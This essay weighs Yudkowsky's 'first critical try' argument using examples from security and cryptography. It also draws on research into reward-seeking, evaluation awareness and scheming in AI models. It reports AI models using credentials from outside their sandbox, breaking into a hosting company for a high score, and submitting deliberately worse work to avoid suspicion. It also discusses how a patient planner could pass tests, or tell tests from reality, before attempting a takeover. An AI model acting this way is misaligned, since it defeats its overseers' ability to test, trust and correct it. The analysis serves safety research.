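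Programmers often respond by imagining attacks and blocking each one. Yudkowsky calls this "ordinary paranoia" and thinks it is the easier half of what the cryptographer Bruce Schneier named the security mindset. The harder half is guarding against mistakes in one's own assumptions. An ordinary paranoid might encrypt a password file and hide the key elsewhere on the disk. But the computer can still recover the passwords, so an attacker may be able to trick it into doing so. A better design stores only a hash of each password, the output of a function that is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. The computer hashes whatever a user types and compares the results. An attacker who steals the file still doesn't have the passwords, so the design doesn't rely on the assumption that the file stays secret.

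Hiding seven keys in seven places would add little protection, because an attacker who has found a way to read two of them can probably read the rest. Apollo's three fuel cells also shared a weakness, and lightning disconnected all of them at once. Lightning hit that weakness by chance, whereas an attacker looks for whatever the copies have in common.

Extra parts can even help the attacker. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an article on a reference site about alignment, gives the example of the Enigma machine, which Germany used in the Second World War. In 1926 its makers added a reflector that sent every letter back through the machine's wheels a second time. This scrambled the message more, but it also meant the machine never encoded a letter as itself. Codebreakers who guessed that a message contained a certain phrase could therefore rule out any position where a letter of the phrase lined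 up with the same letter in the coded text. For a phrase of 20 letters, this eliminates about 1 − (25/26)²⁰, or 54%, of the wrong positions.

Yudkowsky applies the same thinking to AI. He once suggested measuring how fast an AI was improving, in case it made a breakthrough overnight, unobserved. The other person thought such a rapid gain unlikely. Yudkowsky answered that developers shouldn't have to guess, because they could build the system to stop after a set amount of improvement until a person had approved it, which would make it safe at any speed. This design replaces an assumption about speed with one about the measurement, as he partly concedes when he says that some other mistake might still defeat it. The design is worthwhile if the measurement is easier to check than the forecast.

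### Selection without malice

Choosing the option that looks best can do harm even if nobody wants harm, because it favours options that look better than they are. Suppose someone scores a million options, and each score is the option's true value plus a measurement error. Assume the true values and errors are all independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of a million draws from a normal distribution is on average about 4.86 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 4.86 × 1.41 = 6.9. Since the two parts vary equally, each contributes half of the winning score on average.

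| Number of options | Winner's average score | Part of the score that is error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Suppose the chooser adds a margin that covers errors of up to 2. That is enough for about 98% of options picked at random, but for the winner among a million it is too small about 98% of the time. The options and the measurement are the same in both cases, and nobody has cheated.

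The winner is still a good choice here. Its true value averages 3.4, compared with zero for an option picked at random and 4.9 for the best option available. Anyone who knew that the true value and the error varied equally could correct the score by halving it. Rare, large errors are more harmful. Suppose that one option in 10,000 benefits from a flaw in the measurement that adds 20 points to its score. About 100 of the million options do, and the winner will almost certainly be one of them, although a random pick would hardly ever be. The winner's score will be about 23.5 and its true value only about 1.8.

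Arbital gives two examples from AI theory. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical description of an ideal agent that maximizes a reward signal. Hutter imagined that people would control the signal and so teach the agent to do what they wanted. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI would get more reward by seizing control of the signal. Jürgen Schmidhuber, another AI researcher, suggested that an AI would do science and make art if it were rewarded for finding ways to compress what it observes. But it could get far more reward by having a helper encrypt an endless string of zeros, so that the data looked random, and then reveal the key, which would let the AI compress the data to almost nothing. Both systems would be maximizing reward as their formulas define it, without being hostile to anyone.

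Soares makes this distinction too. He says alignment research aims to prevent an AI from becoming an opponent, since trying to outwit an opponent of unlimited intelligence is "a losing game". Yudkowsky agrees that developers should not run a search that would hurt them if it succeeded and then rely on safeguards to make it fail.

Critics reply that the AIs people build are unlikely to pursue one simple formula to its extreme. An AI that is unsure what people want has reason to avoid extreme outcomes, because they are good under only a few of the goals it considers possible. It would also have learned easy facts, such as that people don't want to die. In the example, this corresponds to a measurement with fewer flaws, which helps. A strong enough search might still find the remaining flaws, and it will take experiments to find out whether AI systems search for loopholes in practice.

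### The Maginot Line

Yudkowsky's example of a defence that got only one try is the Maginot Line, a chain of forts that France built from 1929 to stop Germany from winning a war quickly. French commanders left the forested Ardennes region lightly defended because they expected the terrain to slow an attacker until they could bring up troops. In May 1940 German tanks came through the Ardennes, and France surrendered six weeks later.

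An adversary can attack the weakest part of a defence, however strong the rest is. If nine of a country's ten frontier sectors can hold and one can't, an attack on a random sector succeeds 10% of the time, while an attacker who knows which sector is weak always succeeds. Haigh's bad wire would have been more dangerous to the Brooklyn Bridge if he had been trying to make it fall.

Some readers of Yudkowsky's essay thought it got the history slightly wrong. The Maginot Line forts were meant to push a German attack north into Belgium, where the best French troops would meet it, and to that extent they worked. France lost because its commanders misjudged the Ardennes, despite war games that had suggested the danger. The defeat was therefore more a failure of the commanders' reasoning than of the forts, though their mistake became a disaster only because the Germans were looking for it.

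Other readers objected that Germany also had only one try. Its attack could have failed, and Germany had no chance to rehearse it under real conditions. In a war, each side needs only to make fewer serious mistakes than the other, so having a single try doesn't necessarily mean having bad odds. The same applies to an AI that attempts to take over, since it would have to get a complicated plan right the first time against people it could not fully predict.

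This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a single try is hopeless only for the defender. But the two sides are equal only if a failed attack is also final for the attacker. One reader doubted that a failed AI takeover would lead people to prevent later ones for good. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success and people learned nothing from the failures, there would be a 52% chance that at least one of seven attempts succeeded. An AI that could judge its own chances might also wait for a better moment, while the people defending against it would always have to be ready.

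### Ciphers that nobody has proved secure

The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a US standard since 2001, scrambles data with a secret key. People trust it with bank transactions and state secrets, even though nobody has proved that it is secure and well-funded opponents want to break it.

It has two margins. The first is the length of the key. A 128-bit key has 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible values. An attacker who tried a billion billion keys per second would need about five trillion years on average to find the right one. This margin works because cryptographers can estimate a generous upper limit on their opponents' computing power.

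The second margin guards against an attacker finding a shortcut. AES with a 128-bit key applies the same scrambling step, called a round, ten times. Aumasson (2026), in *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, explains that in most attacks on such ciphers, the attacker makes a small change to the input and looks for a pattern in how the output changes. Each round blurs the pattern, so cryptographers attack shortened versions to see how many rounds it can survive. The best attacks on this version of AES reach seven of the ten rounds, leaving a margin of three.

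Even the seven-round attack is only theoretical. The attacker would first have to get someone to encrypt about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages with the same secret key, which would take more than a million billion years at a billion messages per second.

The shortened versions show cryptographers how close attackers have come to breaking the full cipher, much as Fermi's nightly neutron counts showed how close the first reactor was to going critical. The results so far have been reassuring. According to Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*, the previous best seven-round attack dates from 2013. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview made that attack 200 to 800 times faster but did not reach an eighth round. Aumasson thinks the failure to find anything stronger may be the more important result. In December, Meta likewise used AI to extend a statistical test on a weakened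 version of another cipher, AEGIS-128L, from two rounds to four. EconoTimes' *Meta AI research extends tests of weakened AEGIS-128L cipher* (2026) reports that Meta found no weakness in the full cipher.

Aumasson and Green also have a reason to expect these ciphers to resist attack, because the ciphers' designers deliberately leave no mathematical structure that would let an attacker describe the scrambling more simply. Enigma's complication helped the codebreakers because its makers added a part without noticing the regularity it created. AES is also complicated, but its complication comes from repeating a round that is simple enough for outsiders to study thoroughly.

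Proofs have contributed less to this trust than one might expect. Aumasson asked AI models to look for mistakes in the security proofs of papers from a leading cryptography conference in 2026. The models found problems in most of them, though the theorems may still be true. He also mentions VSH, a hashing method whose designers proved that it resisted one kind of attack, but it turned out to be vulnerable to another.

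### When the record was misleading

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret. It can't avoid mathematical structure, because it needs a problem that is hard for everyone except the holder of a secret key. Green points out that people have found only a handful of suitable problems, and too few mathematicians have studied even the oldest ones to be certain no good attack exists.

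Confidence in such a scheme can disappear suddenly, as it did for two schemes in 2022. Both were candidates in a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) competition to find replacements that could withstand quantum computers. In February, Ward Beullens showed that a laptop could break Rainbow, at its lowest proposed security level, in a weekend. Researchers had known about Rainbow since 2005, and it was a finalist in the competition. That summer, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, which was based on an idea from 2011. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that this attack took an hour on a laptop. The attack relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, before SIKE existed.

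HAWK, a method of signing messages to prove who sent them, was a candidate in a later NIST competition. It had survived two years of expert review when Claude Mythos Preview found a better attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000. The researcher who supervised the work was not an expert in the relevant mathematics and gave mostly practical advice. The model found a symmetry in the mathematical object that HAWK is based on. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack but did not know whether anyone could find one.

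The attack roughly halves the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, which its designers offered as a challenge, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. A larger version was designed for 128 bits of security, or about 2¹²⁸ steps, and Aumasson now puts it at 108 bits or less. That is still far out of reach, so in one sense HAWK's margin was large enough. Doubling the keys could restore the original security, but it would detract from HAWK's main attraction, which was being small and fast. The weakness harmed no one because HAWK was not yet in use.

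Green writes that the attack involved no fundamentally new mathematics and applied known tools more thoroughly than people had. Two years of review had therefore been a weaker test than it seemed. The Hacker News (2026) reports similar results from a set of 191 code-breaking tasks that Anthropic and several universities released that month. Five AI models each broke 65% to 86% of the easier schemes and six to twelve of the full-strength schemes in a harder group.

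In early December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies described no immediate threat to the public, and they did not publish their methods or name the affected systems. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had received a briefing and told people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves was affected. These are the two main kinds of public-key cryptography in use, and both date from before 1990. If Prince is right, people had attacked these systems for decades without finding weaknesses that AI found within a few years of learning the subject.

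### What the trust rests on

A cipher's age in years is a poor measure of how well it has been tested. Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of surviving another t hours. We can apply it to ciphers by measuring attackers' effort instead of hours. If AI models soon put ten times as much effort into attacking a scheme as people ever did, the formula gives the scheme a 1 in 11 chance of surviving. This is too pessimistic for AES, because the attacks on its shortened versions provide extra evidence. It may be about right for a new scheme that only a few specialists have examined.

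A failed attack is also weak evidence of security if the attacker didn't try hard. When Anthropic's researcher first asked the model to attack AES, it stopped and wrote that there was nothing easy to find. It made progress only after repeated messages telling it to look for something new. Anyone who had counted the first attempt as a failed attack would have overestimated how hard the problem was. Human cryptographers have a motive to try hard, because they can become famous by publishing a break of a major cipher. But they seldom publish failures, so outsiders can't easily tell how hard anyone has tried. In its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts formed in November 2026, asked AI companies to report which systems their models had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on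 each.

Cryptographers also agree on what counts as a failure. An attack that recovers a secret key has worked, and anyone can run the code to check. Less complete attacks are harder to judge. Two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to convince themselves that the seven-round attack on AES was correct, even though the model had found it in a week.

Schneier (2026) writes in *Will AI Break Cryptography This Week?* that cryptographers also assume someone will make a breakthrough and design conservatively, so a result that shocks the field may be far from letting anyone read real messages. When a scheme fails, people can replace it. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, describes cryptography as "designed around the possibility of its own obsolescence". After the December announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI brought forward the replacement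 of their own systems by several years, to the first half of 2027.

### Could a first critical try have this kind of trust?

Cryptographers attack each other's ciphers, and developers could copy part of this method. They could invite outsiders and other AIs to attack their safeguards and pay them for success. They could also test deliberately weakened safeguards to see how much of the protection an attack gets through.

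The most important part of cryptographic testing is harder to copy for AI. A cryptographer who tests AES has much the same mathematics and computers as a real opponent, and can attack the full cipher without hurting anyone. Before a first critical try, nobody can safely let an AI that is able to take over attack the actual safeguards with a real chance of winning. Every earlier attacker is weaker, and HAWK shows that the failures of weaker attackers may be weak evidence that a stronger one will fail. A failed attack by an AI is also no evidence that the safeguards work if the AI was not trying. Researchers don't yet agree on how to tell whether an AI is aligned, whereas a stolen key is easy to recognize.

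Cryptography includes some tries that nobody can repeat. The US National Security Agency warned in December 2026 that opponents are already storing encrypted messages to read once they can. A new cipher can't protect a message that an opponent has already copied. If a secret must last 30 years, the cipher has to be right the first time, against attackers who will have 30 more years of mathematics and much better AI.

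The review group advises using the highest security level that an application can support, and combining schemes based on different mathematical problems so that an attacker has to break both. If each scheme had a 10% chance of failing within 30 years, and the failures were independent, the chance of losing the secret would be 1%. Combining schemes differs from hiding seven keys on one disk, because no single trick is known to break both schemes. But the failures would not be fully independent, since an AI much better at mathematics in general would be a greater threat to both.

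## Would an advanced AI act as an adversary of its testers?

AI models often act on guesses about how someone will score their work, and at least one of the most capable usually suspects it is being tested. There is no good evidence yet that any of them is following a long-term plan against its developers. A far more capable system with such a plan could pass every test until the first critical try.

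### What each side has to assume

Yudkowsky's comparison with lending someone ten dollars works because the borrower can think ahead. Suppose a stranger is equally likely to be honest or a careless thief who keeps the money half the time. After ten repaid loans, the chance that the stranger is a thief falls from 50% to about 0.1%. But a patient thief, waiting for a billion-dollar loan, would repay every small one. If the stranger is equally likely to be honest or a patient thief, the chance stays at 50% however many small loans are repaid.

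He also imagines a Greek city whose philosophers choose a future dictator by watching how a boy behaves. The boy knows they are watching, and he will have a different mind when he grows up. These two problems are separate, because a system can change as it becomes more capable without trying to fool anyone. The argument about the thief applies to an AI only if it has aims that conflict with its developers', can tell a test from a real opportunity, and cares enough about the future to behave well in the meantime.

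Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5%, argued in 2023 that the training process is not an adversary. In computer security, he says, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers adapt to it. But a training method that gives an AI good values 99% of the time keeps that success rate, because nothing in the method is "thinking back". Pope accepts that people try to trick chatbots into breaking their rules, but says that chatbots don't try to trick themselves. He compares them to people, almost any of whom could behave badly in extreme pain or hunger, and says we still trust those who try to avoid such situations.

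Pope agrees that a misaligned AI would be an adversary once it existed. One reader replied that developers therefore need a security mindset when they choose what to train for, because training searches for a program that scores well, and most scoring rules might lead it to a bad one. I think Pope is right about the training process, but selection can exploit measurement errors even without an opponent, as the earlier example of picking the best of a million options shows. Developers also have to know that their method works 99% of the time, and the 1% of systems that turn out badly may look good on purpose.

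Christiano expects researchers to meet deception while they can still study it. One reason, according to Sam Marks, another alignment researcher, is that AIs may try to deceive people before they are any good at it, which would give developers some chances to fix the problem. Others add that if deception appears late, developers can first get a lot of safety work out of AIs that are still honest.

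This view assumes that the clumsy stage lasts long enough for people to notice it, and that they then remove its cause rather than just the cases they can see. Suppose a model tells 100 kinds of lie and its graders can recognize 90 of them. If training removes those 90, the model lies much less, but the graders no longer catch any of its lies. A developer who looked only at the number of lies caught would conclude that the model had become honest.

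### Three kinds of system

An AI could fail a first critical try without being an adversary. An indifferent system responds to its task and takes no account of who is testing it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting a coin, and a pneumonia detector that learned to recognize which hospital took the X-rays. Both did well in training for the wrong reasons, but neither was hiding anything, so a wider range of tests could expose the fault.

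Other systems exploit their grader, the program or person that scores their work. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. In reward-hacking, a model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend. In reward-seeking, it works out what would score well and acts on that. A program that steered a boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking, but it had no concept of reward to seek. A model that could fake its results but doesn't, because it decides a grader would probably notice, is reward-seeking, even though it behaves as its designers wanted.

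A planner has an aim beyond the task, and it behaves well so that people will leave that aim unchanged or give the planner more power.

| System | Why it behaves well in tests | When it may stop | What a clean test record shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Training gave it suitable habits | In unfamiliar conditions | Safety in similar conditions |
| Exploits its grader | It expects good behaviour to score well | When it expects no grader, or one that is easy to fool | Safety under competent grading |
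| Plans against its developers | Good behaviour serves a later aim | When it expects to succeed | Almost nothing about a real chance to take over |

Real models may not fit neatly into one row. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes current misbehaviour as "somewhat incoherent" but increasingly similar to the pursuit of a good score. A model might think about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

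An AI that exploits its graders might, in the extreme case, try to seize control of the scoring itself, as Højmark and colleagues note and much as Hay expected of AIXI. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay was therefore too reassuring in suggesting that people could recover from any alignment failure that didn't produce a planner, and that the main question is how often failures produce one. But a system that exploits its graders would have less reason than a planner to wait years for the right moment, so people would be more likely to see smaller attempts first.

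Carlsmith cautions that an AI that lies or cheats on its tasks because training rewarded it for doing so will not necessarily try to take over as soon as it can. He also treats adversarial behaviour as an additional difficulty, beyond the general one of predicting what happens in situations nobody can test. He is confident, for instance, that his best friend would not kill him if given the chance, even though the friend has never had one.

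### Do models follow the grader?

It is hard to tell a model that wants to please its grader from one that wants to do what its developers intend, because both behave the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark and colleagues told them apart by changing what models believed. They studied versions of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training and were saved at different points in reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more common.

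The researchers trained two copies of a version, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
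|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In the early version, the belief that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise (the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it). In the late version, the same belief multiplied those odds by nearly 70. But the late version was the more honest of the two when it believed that honesty would score well, so training had made its honesty depend more on what it believed the grader rewarded, rather than simply making it dishonest.

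The design needed two opposing preferences because a model may assume that the people it tries to please agree with one another. In early experiments, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leaders and then taught it that an invented European law required a certain coding style. The model adopted the style because it inferred that the leaders would support the law. With opposing preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please on short programming tasks.

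On 14 coding tests, o3 also moved towards the grader's supposed preferences on average as training went on, even on trivial questions such as which quotation marks to use. It changed much less when the researchers instead contrasted users' preferences with those of OpenAI's leaders. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat for reward raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

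The experiment shows that this kind of training can strengthen grader-following, at least in programming. It doesn't show how often a released model would break a promise, because developers add safety training before release. It also can't distinguish a model that pursues a good score for its own sake from one that pursues it for some later purpose, since both would follow the grader here.

The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) reports a course project that tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One course project can't overturn the original result, but it counts against the statement two days later by Meinke, a co-author of the original experiment, that models now become reward-seekers fairly consistently. Olmo may have had too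 little of the relevant training, in which case more might still produce the effect.

The method also weakens the comparison between AIs and borrowers. Nobody can copy a borrower and convince one copy that the ten dollars is really a billion, but researchers can do something similar with a model, without putting a clue in the prompt that the model might recognize as part of a test. The method works only if the model recalls the planted beliefs and accepts them. Højmark and colleagues found no clear case of a model doubting them, but in some settings the models often failed to recall them. A much more capable system might also notice that they didn't fit the rest of what it knew.

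### How a motive spreads

Reinforcement learning makes traits that accompany high scores more common, whether or not anyone wanted them. Biologists describe a similar process with the Price equation. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average level between generations equals the covariance between the trait and relative reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to AI, with reward in place of reproductive success. In a small simulation, traits increased if they were positively correlated with reward and declined if they were negatively correlated, closely following the equation.

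*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a related equation to forecast how behaviours will change during training. In the simplest version of such an equation, each batch of training changes a behaviour's log-odds (the natural logarithm of its odds) by a constant times the behaviour's advantage in reward over the alternatives, measured in standard deviations. The developers fitted the constant on a single training run, and their predictions of how much each part of the reward would rise correlated at 0.79 with the results of 318 runs. They could also predict, from measurements made before training, whether a given reward would make a misbehaviour more or less common.

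The equation implies that being rare at the start gives little protection. Suppose each batch adds 0.01 to the log-odds of a misbehaviour. If it starts in one answer in 1,000, it reaches half of all answers after about 690 batches. If it starts in one in a million, it takes about 1,380 batches, only twice as many. But in practice, a behaviour that rare may never appear in the samples, in which case training can't reinforce it.

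It also suggests why training might fail to remove a planner. A planner that always behaves well earns the same reward as an honest model, so g is zero and training favours neither. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason for some optimism. A planner has to keep an extra thought, which is to seek a good score only while this serves its real aim. If that thought never affects its behaviour in training, it may fade and leave a system that just seeks good scores. This is a plausible guess about how networks learn, but it needs to be tested experimentally.

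In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues gave a more general account of these pressures in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, which has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Their framework predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings, such as seeking reward. If a model trains equally on 100 kinds of task, a trick that works on only one kind helps it 1% of the time, while working out what the grader will reward can help every time. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking outcompete other strategies even if it starts out very rare.

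But trying to do what the developers intend is also a strategy that works everywhere. It scores worse than reward-seeking only where the grader rewards something the developers don't want. Better grading should therefore shrink the advantage of reward-seeking, though it doesn't give the honest strategy an advantage over it.

Some evidence suggests that training can spread good traits too. OpenAI supplemented a model's usual training with a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and concern for human welfare, using realistic situations from fields such as health, law and engineering. The model also improved on dozens of separate tests of reward-hacking, deception and other problems, an encouraging sign that the benefits spread beyond the training situations. But a model that had become better at guessing what graders want would probably improve on many of the same tests.

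The equations let developers predict traits they can measure, provided the training resembles training already studied. They don't show how a trait will affect a system's behavior once the system has options that no training task offered.

### Do better models cheat less?

*Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), from the security company Gray Swan, measured the share of runs in which AI agents cheated across 25 scenarios. The strongest models did not cheat the most, which suggests that cheating does not come automatically with capability.

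| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The first three are among the strongest models available, and they cheat far less than the last two. The gap between Google's two models is almost as wide as the gap between developers. Capable AI therefore doesn't have to cheat at high rates, and developers' choices probably matter a lot. But even at the lowest rate, 0.8% per task, an agent would have a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 tasks if the tasks were independent.

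Anthropic's models improved quickly on a different test, according to Help Net Security's report on the November 2026 release of Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic placed its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to keep a program away from other systems. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Christiano and Marks would hope to see developers find misconduct like this while it is survivable and then reduce it.

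Neither set of results shows why a model behaved well. A reward-seeker that expected the grader to catch it would also have a low rate. Meinke argues that the reason matters because reward-seekers generalize badly. He cites an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get a high score. Training had surely never rewarded that action, so he thinks they reached it by reasoning about what would score well. If he is right, a model doesn't need a long-term plan to do serious damage outside its task.

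### When the model suspects a test

Good test results are harder to interpret when an AI system recognizes that it is probably being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

Mythos 5.2's suspicion that it was being tested could alone account for the whole fall in unauthorised access. It suspected a test in 96% of scenarios. If it never broke the rules in those, and broke them in the remaining 4% as often as Mythos 5 did (39%), its overall rate would be about 1.6%, which is lower than the observed 3.1%.

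This calculation combines two different tests and assumes that Mythos 5 never held back out of suspicion, so it shows only a possibility, and there is evidence against it. Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, did almost as well as Mythos 5.2, at 3.3%, even though Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than its other recent models. Some of the improvement is therefore probably real, unless Opus 5.5 had suspicions it didn't voice.

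The 96% figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use, because testers would need to know how often it suspects a test in real use too. If that rate were 90%, its suspicion would barely distinguish the two, and a model that planned to act against its testers only when it didn't suspect a test would rarely act. If the rate were only 5%, the model could behave well in tests and differently elsewhere.

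An imperfect planner might still reveal itself. If it misbehaved whenever it didn't suspect a test, and had an independent 4% chance of not suspecting each one, 100 tests would have a 98% chance of catching it at least once. A patient planner would instead wait until it was nearly certain that an opportunity was real. Carlsmith points out that testers can't fake some situations, such as one in which somebody has factored a particular very large number. An AI could in principle treat that factorization as proof that it wasn't being tested.

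Models can also game tests for reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues describe a model that chose the option users preferred, even though a grader was said to prefer another. The model had decided that graders would really reward choosing users. Its answer looked like loyalty to users, and only its written reasoning revealed the motive. Other models may not write down such reasoning, and whether researchers can find it inside a network is a separate question.

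### Is there evidence of long-term plans?

In recent evidence, the closest thing to planning is reasoning about training. In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, without prompting, how its actions during training will shape future models. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, which is not a plan against them. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect those goals, so the report shows that one part of planning can arise unprompted.

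A model can also hide something from its graders without any aim beyond the task. Højmark and colleagues mention a Claude Mythos model that got unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score would look suspicious. The model apparently aimed only to get through that task, but it adjusted its behaviour to what it expected a checker to notice, as a model waiting for a chance to act against its testers would also have to do.

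*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models probably seek reward for its own sake, which would put them closer to the second case than to the third. According to the same paper, the difference matters for repairing a model. If a model pleases its graders to achieve some other goal later, further training may teach it more about what graders want without changing that goal.

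Some experiments suggest that the boundary is not fixed. Højmark and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which training a model to cheat openly also made it misbehave in unrelated situations. Changing the instructions to allow the cheating reduced this effect but did not eliminate it. Developers therefore have a way to intervene, but a grading fault in one task can also affect a model's behavior in unrelated ones.

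Researchers would ideally test for a planner by giving an AI a fake chance to take over that it believes is real. Planting that belief, as Højmark and colleagues did with beliefs about graders, might work if the system can't detect that the belief was planted. But Carlsmith notes that fewer situations are safe as an AI becomes more capable. Testers can talk freely with a weak model, but talking to a superhuman manipulator might be dangerous even during a test.

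## Is AI understood well enough for such confidence today?

AI developers can forecast how accurately a larger model will predict text, but not what it will aim for. They can describe what many parts of a model do, but seldom how those parts combine to produce a decision. When they call a current model safe, they rely mostly on its behaviour in tests, on monitoring, and on its limited ability to cause a catastrophe.

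### A design that should work

Yudkowsky judges a risky project by what its engineers know at the start. According to known science, a space probe's initial design will work for straightforward reasons unless something surprising happens. NASA spends years testing and checking to deal with the surprises.

Yudkowsky then imagines someone asking an aerospace engineer to apply the same careful process to a contagious virus that stops people from ageing. The engineer would refuse because nobody knows what such a virus would look like, so there is no design to test. If NASA's reviewers went ahead anyway, they would mostly find that the virus was unsafe to release. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence is further from a workable design than the virus, since biologists understand ageing much better than anyone understands what goes on inside a language model.

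Current AI doesn't pass this test. Developers choose a network's size, its training data and the behaviour that training rewards, and an automatic procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the network scores well. No established theory predicts which aims the network will have afterwards. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has been nearly as blunt about this as Yudkowsky. *Tracing Thought in Language Models* quotes him as saying in April 2025 that the lack of understanding is "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology".

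The test may be too strict, though. Engineers could know that a model's computer has no connection to the internet without knowing anything about the model's aims. This knowledge protects less against a system that is good at finding flaws in computers, but it doesn't require a theory of minds.

### Alchemy and metallurgy

Yudkowsky compares AI developers with medieval alchemists, who had many observations and some recipes that worked, but couldn't predict which new recipe would work or explain why. He admits that early metallurgy would be a more polite comparison. Before the twentieth century, metalworkers mixed, heated and cooled metals and recorded the results without knowing how the crystals inside were arranged. He prefers alchemy because metalworkers didn't usually promise that their metals would make people immortal, so the comparison is as much about how much developers promise as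 about how much they know. In his view, a developer who experiments with language models and claims nothing about controlling superintelligence is like a diligent metalworker.

People have often built reliable things from craft knowledge, and Amodei overlooks a good deal of history when he calls our lack of understanding of AI "unprecedented." Smiths made fine steel for centuries before anyone could explain it, and people took aspirin for about 70 years before researchers discovered how it works.

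In 2023, Soares complained in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that AI had stopped being a science of minds once developers found they could get further by training enormous networks. One reader replied with the example of the Wright brothers, who started from the published data on wings, found that much of it was wrong, and collected their own. They solved steering only after their gliders flew well enough for them to study the problem. The reader argued that the people who experiment with working AI are the ones doing science, and that theories that predate working AI deserve little respect.

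That is a fair answer to anyone who wants the theory to come first, but the Wrights made hundreds of glides over soft sand, where a bad one usually meant only a repair. Craft knowledge comes from repetition and is reliable in conditions like those in which people gained it. During the Second World War, American shipyards welded the plates of cargo ships together instead of riveting them. Some of the ships cracked in cold seas, and a few broke in two. The steel became brittle in the cold, and a crack that would often have stopped at the edge of a riveted plate could run through a weld into the next one. Long experience with riveted ships had not prepared the yards for this.

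The shipyards could strengthen the next ship. Craft knowledge may likewise be enough to build AI systems that are useful and mostly well behaved, as long as developers can repair the ones that aren't.

### What scaling laws predict

The most successful forecasts in AI come from scaling laws, which relate a model's average error to its size and the amount of text it learns from. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one to more than 400 language models:

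L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text, and L is the average error in predicting the next token. The 1.69 remains however large the model gets, because text is partly unpredictable. With 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, L is 1.94, which is equivalent to guessing among about seven equally likely tokens. Increasing both parameters and tokens tenfold lowers L to 1.81, or about six equally likely tokens.

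OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had forecast the final error of GPT-4 from models that used at most one ten-thousandth as much computing. The forecast was correct and was made before GPT-4 was built, so in a narrow sense developers do understand AI well enough to predict a result in advance.

But we can learn almost nothing about a model's motives from its average error. Suppose a model acted on a harmful aim in one text in ten million, and its error on those texts was 10 higher. Its average error would rise by 0.000001, which nobody would notice in a figure like 1.94. Developers also measure this error before the later training that most shapes how a model behaves as an assistant.

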